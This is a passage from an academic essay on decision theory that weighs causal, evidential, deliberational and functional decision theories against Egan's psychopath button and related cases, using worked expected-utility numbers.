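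So the experiment can't show that the intuition about the button is a mistake unless we already have reason to reject EDT. The analogy is also loose, because in the prisoner's dilemma you should defect whatever you learn about the other player. Paul should press if he learns that he isn't a psychopath and refrain if he learns that he is, so he can refrain while unsure without making the same error. And if people were prone to this confusion, we would expect them to want Susan to give up smoking too, but most don't.

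### Hedging between theories

William MacAskill's *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016) suggests that our intuitions about both Susan and Paul arise because we are unsure which decision theory is right. On this explanation, we give each theory some weight and follow the one according to which more is at stake.

This applies to the button only if the theories' scores are comparable. MacAskill argues that they are, because EDT and CDT agree whenever an act is not evidence about anything it doesn't affect. They agree about button A, for example. Pressing the psychopath button scores 8 under CDT and −22 under EDT. If e is your credence in EDT and the rest is in CDT, pressing is worth 8(1 − e) − 22e = 8 − 30e on average. Refraining is worth 0, so it is better once e exceeds 8/30, or about 27%.

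MacAskill supports the idea by changing the stakes. Suppose Susan barely cares about smoking, and the lesion makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday, which is tomorrow. He thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke, though smoking still wouldn't harm her. Now suppose it is 1890, pressing would kill the infant Hitler, and Paul has only hours to live anyway. MacAskill thinks Paul should press. These are mostly his own reactions, and he reports that some causalists disagree about Susan.

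If he is right, refraining is a sensible response to uncertainty, but our intuition is not evidence against CDT, because someone 70% confident in CDT would refrain too. This explanation suits Williamson better than the bias explanations do, since it doesn't require him to accuse anyone of a mistake.

But hedging between EDT and CDT should make us even keener to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor and value counted in dollars, taking one box is better by 979,000 under EDT and worse by 1,000 under CDT, so a credence in EDT of just over 0.1% would be enough to favour it. Yet opinion about Newcomb's problem is divided, while almost everyone agrees that pressing the button is wrong.

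MacAskill reduces the gap by valuing a sure $1,000 about as much as a 1% chance of $1,000,000, and assuming that Paul wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of death to be rid of psychopaths. If death is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.001, then a credence of about 1% in EDT is enough to favour not pressing. But these figures also require a psychopath to be about 4,000 times as likely to press as a non-psychopath, so hedging explains the intuition best in the least believable versions of the case.

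Hedging may also create a bigger problem for a causalist than the button does. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019) argue that an altruist who hedges between CDT and EDT should follow EDT when the two conflict, even if she is much more confident in CDT. A causalist who explains away the intuition by hedging could therefore keep CDT as a theory but seldom act on it.

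## What deliberational, evidential and functional decision theories say about the button

Williamson's explanations of the intuition don't question how CDT arrives at its recommendation to press. CDT evaluates pressing using the credence of 0.05 that Paul has before he makes up his mind. James Joyce, in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012), argues that this applies CDT too early, because Paul learns something about himself when he notices that pressing looks better, and he should take it into account before he acts.

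Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces this to Joyce's requirement that your beliefs take account of all freely available, relevant information before you decide. Paul's leanings are such information, because they bear on whether he is a psychopath and he has only to notice them. So he has to keep revising his credences until he reaches a deliberational equilibrium, where his leanings give him no new information.

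### Where deliberation ends

Let x again be your credence that you will press. On the standard numbers, your credence that you are a psychopath is 0.8x. Pressing therefore scores 10 − 40 × 0.8x = 10 − 32x, while refraining always scores 0.

| Credence that you will press | Credence that you are a psychopath | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 5/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
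| 0.5 | 0.4 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −22 |

Brian Skyrms, whose model of deliberation Joyce uses, describes rules for revising x that "seek the good". Under such a rule, you raise your credence that you will do something exactly when it looks better than what you currently expect from the choice as a whole. For example, you might repeatedly add a hundredth of pressing's current score to x. Starting from 1/16, x rises to 0.1425, then to about 0.197 and 0.234, and gradually approaches 5/16. If you add five hundredths of the score instead, x jumps to 0.4625, where pressing scores −4.8, then falls to 0.2225, and the swings shrink until x settles at 5/16. If you add more than a sixteenth of the score each time, the swings don't die out. Armendt notes that continuous revision avoids such swings in simple cases like this one, and that revision in steps will also settle if your reactions weaken over time.

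At the equilibrium, both acts score 0. Joyce holds that you may then pick either, and that CDT endorsed this all along. If so, Egan was wrong to say that CDT recommends pressing. But CDT still permits pressing, which people who share Egan's intuition think is irrational. On this view, CDT would permit pressing even if the stakes were higher. If death were worth −3,000 instead of −30, the equilibrium would fall to a credence of about 1 in 240 that you will press, but the acts would still tie there.

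Frank Arntzenius's version of the view does better on this point. He treats acting in equilibrium as performing a mixture of the two acts in proportion to your credences. Paul would in effect press with a probability of 5/16 on the standard numbers and 1/240 with the higher stakes, so the worse death is, the closer he comes to refraining. Arntzenius also drops the idea that the agent reaches equilibrium by gradually revising her credences. On his view, an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong credences, so she must be in equilibrium from the start.

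That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that is supposed to support Paul's credences. Of the 1,600 people in his position, 80 are psychopaths. If all 1,600 were in equilibrium, each would have a credence of 0.25 that they were a psychopath, although only one in twenty is. If 5/16 of them pressed, there would be 500 pressers, of whom at most 80, or 16%, could be psychopaths. Paul can keep the figure of 80% for pressers only if he thinks that psychopaths are far more common among people who reason as he does than among the 1,600.

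### Advice that changes with the moment

Armendt defends CDT without requiring an equilibrium. On what he calls the Simple Response, CDT endorses whichever act has the highest expected utility by your credences at each moment of deliberation. Its advice to Paul therefore changes whenever his credence that he is a psychopath crosses 1/4. Armendt's own example is Murder Lesion, Egan's case of Mary and the lesion that ruins her aim. He thinks Egan applies the advice for Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed, and then blames CDT for the mismatch.

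Armendt also explains the intuition, but differently from Williamson. On his account, we imagine Mary deciding to shoot, see that she would then expect to miss, and stop there. One more step would make her expect to refrain, and so make shooting look better again. Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first step. This is a fair complaint, though someone who thinks that the sizes of the shortfalls matter could reply that they are still 22 and 10 however many times the steps are repeated.

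On the Simple Response, what Paul should do can depend on when the telephone rings. If he reacts strongly enough to overshoot the equilibrium, as in the second example above, he has reason to refrain when interrupted after one step and reason to press when interrupted after two. Armendt accepts this, because an adviser who changes his advice as relevant news comes in isn't being capricious. Armendt suggests that in practice, once you see that your deliberation is heading for a tie, you should just pick.

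He also says that an agent should go on deliberating only if doing so has at least as much expected utility as acting now. By Paul's initial credences, pressing now has an expected utility of 8. Deliberating to the equilibrium and then pressing with a probability of 5/16 has an expected utility of only 5/16 × 8 = 2.5, because deliberating wouldn't change whether he is a psychopath. So CDT initially recommends pressing without further deliberation, even though deliberation itself carries no penalty. Joyce therefore can't derive his requirement from what CDT recommends at the outset. The requirement needs a separate justification as a rule about what Paul should believe, and Armendt does treat it as an addition to CDT.

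Williamson is closer to Armendt than to Joyce, since he stands by CDT's advice at your present credences. At 0.05, Paul should press, and that advice isn't wrong just because he would think differently after deciding. This fits the two-button argument, which Schwarz grants if your beliefs stay fixed. But suppose Paul has decided to press and hasn't yet done so. If his decision has already raised his credence to 0.8, he should now stop, by the same formula. Williamson's defence thus supports pressing only for someone who acts before learning anything about himself from his decision.

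Schwarz argues instead that CDT recommends a state of indecision. This avoids endorsing either act and explains why both seem wrong once chosen. It is less clear how Paul should act on this recommendation. If he stays undecided until the chance to press has gone, he has in effect refrained. If he can foresee this, he should be sure that he won't press, and pressing then scores 10. So the indecision has to be the kind that might really end in pressing, and people who find pressing irrational will still object.

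A causalist can also try to recommend refraining outright, by holding that decision theory evaluates intentions rather than acts. An intention sets a default, which you follow unless you reconsider. Suppose that sensible people habitually reconsider an intention when much more seems to be at stake than when they formed it, and keep it when much less does. If Paul forms the intention to press, he expects to lose 8 by abandoning it, but he then comes to expect that he would lose 22 by keeping it. So he reconsiders and decides to refrain, expecting to lose 22 if he goes back to pressing. Once he has settled on refraining, he expects to lose only 10 by sticking to it, so he doesn't reconsider again. If he foresees all this, he has no reason to form the intention to press, since he would waste some effort and end up refraining anyway.

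This defence reaches Egan's verdict while keeping CDT. But the verdict depends mostly on the habit of reconsidering, and that habit is sensitive to the difference between 22 and 10, which CDT's own formula does not take into account. If a world without psychopaths were worth 30 to Paul, the later stakes would no longer be lower, and the habit wouldn't protect his decision to refrain. The defence also requires a gap between deciding and acting, so it doesn't help someone who can press the button on impulse.

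### Evidential decision theory and Williamson's later view

EDT avoids these complications, since it recommends refraining whatever you currently expect to do. Williamson denies that this settles anything. An evidentialist holds fixed the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, and lets the probability that Paul is a psychopath vary with what he does. A causalist holds that probability fixed and varies only the act. Pressing comes out worse than refraining by 22 on the evidentialist's calculation and better by 8 on the causalist's. Neither side can appeal to its result without first choosing what to hold fixed, so the argument ends in stalemate.

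EDT and CDT may also disagree less about the button than it appears from the numbers. According to the tickle defence of EDT, developed by Ellery Eells, if a condition leads people to act only by giving them a certain desire, someone who has noticed that desire gets no further evidence of the condition by acting on it. Suppose psychopathy makes people press only by making them want to, and Paul knows how much he wants to. If that desire is strong evidence that he is a psychopath, his credence is already high and CDT also recommends refraining. If it isn't, pressing won't raise his credence and EDT also recommends pressing. Egan's case therefore works only if pressing gives Paul evidence about himself that he can't get by introspection.

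In the fourth chapter of the thesis, Williamson goes further than declaring a stalemate. He argues that neither standard is irrational, but that instability gives us practical reasons to adopt EDT. To see how instability can be a practical problem, suppose a lever controls the button and is now set to "refrain". At noon the machine will do whatever the lever is set to, and until then Paul can move it for a fee of 1. If he expects to leave it alone, he is sure that he isn't a psychopath, so moving it to "press" looks like a gain of 10. Once he has moved it, moving it back looks like a gain of 22. Each move seems well worth the fee, but after two moves he has paid 2 and the lever is back where it started. A causalist who foresees this may refuse to start, but she needs a further rule for deciding where to stop. An evidentialist leaves the lever alone. She can also make a plan, or leave instructions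 with someone else, without expecting to reject them as soon as she has settled on them.

The strength of these reasons depends on what else a person would face after adopting EDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a case in which following EDT loses money. You hear a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and you will pay, or it is true and you won't. The letter arrives. Paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound, so EDT compares −1,000 with −1,000,000 and recommends paying. But paying has no effect on the termites. People who would pay get the letter only when their houses are sound, and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse get it only when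 their houses are already infested, and keep the $1,000. The case is at least as far-fetched as Paul's button, so it doesn't cancel Williamson's practical reasons, but it shows that following EDT can also leave people worse off.

Strictly, Williamson's later view doesn't undermine his 2021 defence. Egan claimed that the button case refutes CDT, and a practical reason to adopt a rival theory doesn't show that CDT is false. But the later view makes the defence less useful to a causalist who wanted guidance, because Paul learns both that pressing would be rational and that he would be better off as the sort of person who doesn't reason that way.

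### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein agree with Egan that both EDT and CDT face fatal counterexamples. Unlike him, they offer a replacement, functional decision theory (FDT), on which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. FDT scores an act with the same kind of average as CDT, but it supposes that the procedure outputs that act, whereas CDT supposes only that you perform it.

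The difference matters when a copy of you is involved. In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, CDT recommends defecting, because your choice has no effect on your twin's. FDT recommends cooperating, because your twin's decision procedure must give the same output as yours, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. But FDT ignores some correlations. It recommends refusing the termite letter, since no decision procedure determines whether a house has termites.

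Soares and Levinstein apply FDT to a version of Death in Damascus in which life is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and Death predicts perfectly. Joyce's deliberation ends with a credence of 0.5005 that you will stay. Soares and Levinstein assume that you then choose by tossing a coin weighted to match that credence, and that Death can also predict how the coin lands. So you flee almost half the time, and pay $1 to die in Aleppo. Under FDT, Death's prediction matches whatever your decision procedure outputs, so you can't escape, and you should stay and save the dollar.

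FDT's recommendation about the button depends on how being a psychopath is connected to Paul's decision procedure. Suppose first that being a psychopath consists partly in having a procedure that outputs "press" in situations like this. Then supposing a different output means supposing a different sort of person. Pressing scores −22 and refraining scores 0, so Paul should refrain. This verdict is stable, because Paul's becoming sure that he will refrain doesn't change what would be true of him if his procedure had output "press".

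Suppose instead that psychopathy is a separate condition, fixed in childhood, which merely makes pressing more likely. The output of Paul's procedure then makes no difference to whether he has it. FDT keeps his credence at 0.05, scores pressing at 8 and recommends it, just as CDT does, and it is unstable in the same way. If Paul is unsure which account is right, the arithmetic is the same as for hedging between EDT and CDT, and he should refrain once his credence in the first account exceeds about 27%. So FDT matches the common intuition only given a substantive assumption about psychopathy that Egan's story doesn't include.

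The same difficulty is more pressing in Murder Lesion, because a lesion looks like a physical fact that no output could alter. Suppose Mary's credence that she would hit Alfred is 0.9 at first and 0.2 if she shoots, and that a hit is worth 10 and a miss −10. If the lesion acts on her mood and her hand, and her procedure's output makes no difference to whether she has it, then FDT scores shooting at 8. If the lesion changes the procedure itself, so that only a damaged procedure outputs "shoot", there is a case for scoring shooting at −6, which favours refraining. Soares and Levinstein discuss Murder Lesion as an alleged counterexample to FDT and argue that FDT gives the right verdict once the case is correctly specified. But that specification has to include how the lesion works, which Egan's readers didn't need to know to form an opinion about Mary.

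Evidentialists and defenders of FDT respond differently to the two-button argument. An evidentialist prefers button A because of what pressing each button would reveal. A defender of FDT who accepts the first account of psychopathy can deny that the buttons are equally good, because whether Paul is a psychopath depends on what his decision procedure outputs. Soares and Levinstein argue more generally that CDT's dependency hypotheses are inadequate because they leave out dependence that is logical rather than causal. Williamson's appeal to dominance therefore fails against someone who accepts both FDT and that account of psychopathy. On the second account, FDT treats the buttons as equally good, and Williamson's argument succeeds.

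Schwarz has criticised FDT for giving weight to outcomes that are no longer open. In one of his examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, even though you already exist and nothing you do now could change that.

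A defender of FDT can reply that the example stipulates an extraordinary link: father and child run the same procedure on the same problem. If the father merely had similar wishes, FDT wouldn't recommend children. If they do run the same procedure, the reasoning that seems absurd here is also what leads twins to cooperate, so Schwarz would have to give up that result too. Schwarz can accept this, as causalists generally do. The reply also needs more than FDT's defenders have yet provided. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT must say what would follow if a procedure had an output that it logically can't have, and when two procedures are similar enough to count as one.

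Even if the reply succeeds, it helps little with the button. Your twin runs your decision procedure, your father ran it, and Death predicted its output. But Paul didn't become a psychopath because someone ran or predicted his procedure. Unless being a psychopath partly consists in having that procedure, its output controls whether he presses the button but not whether he is a psychopath.
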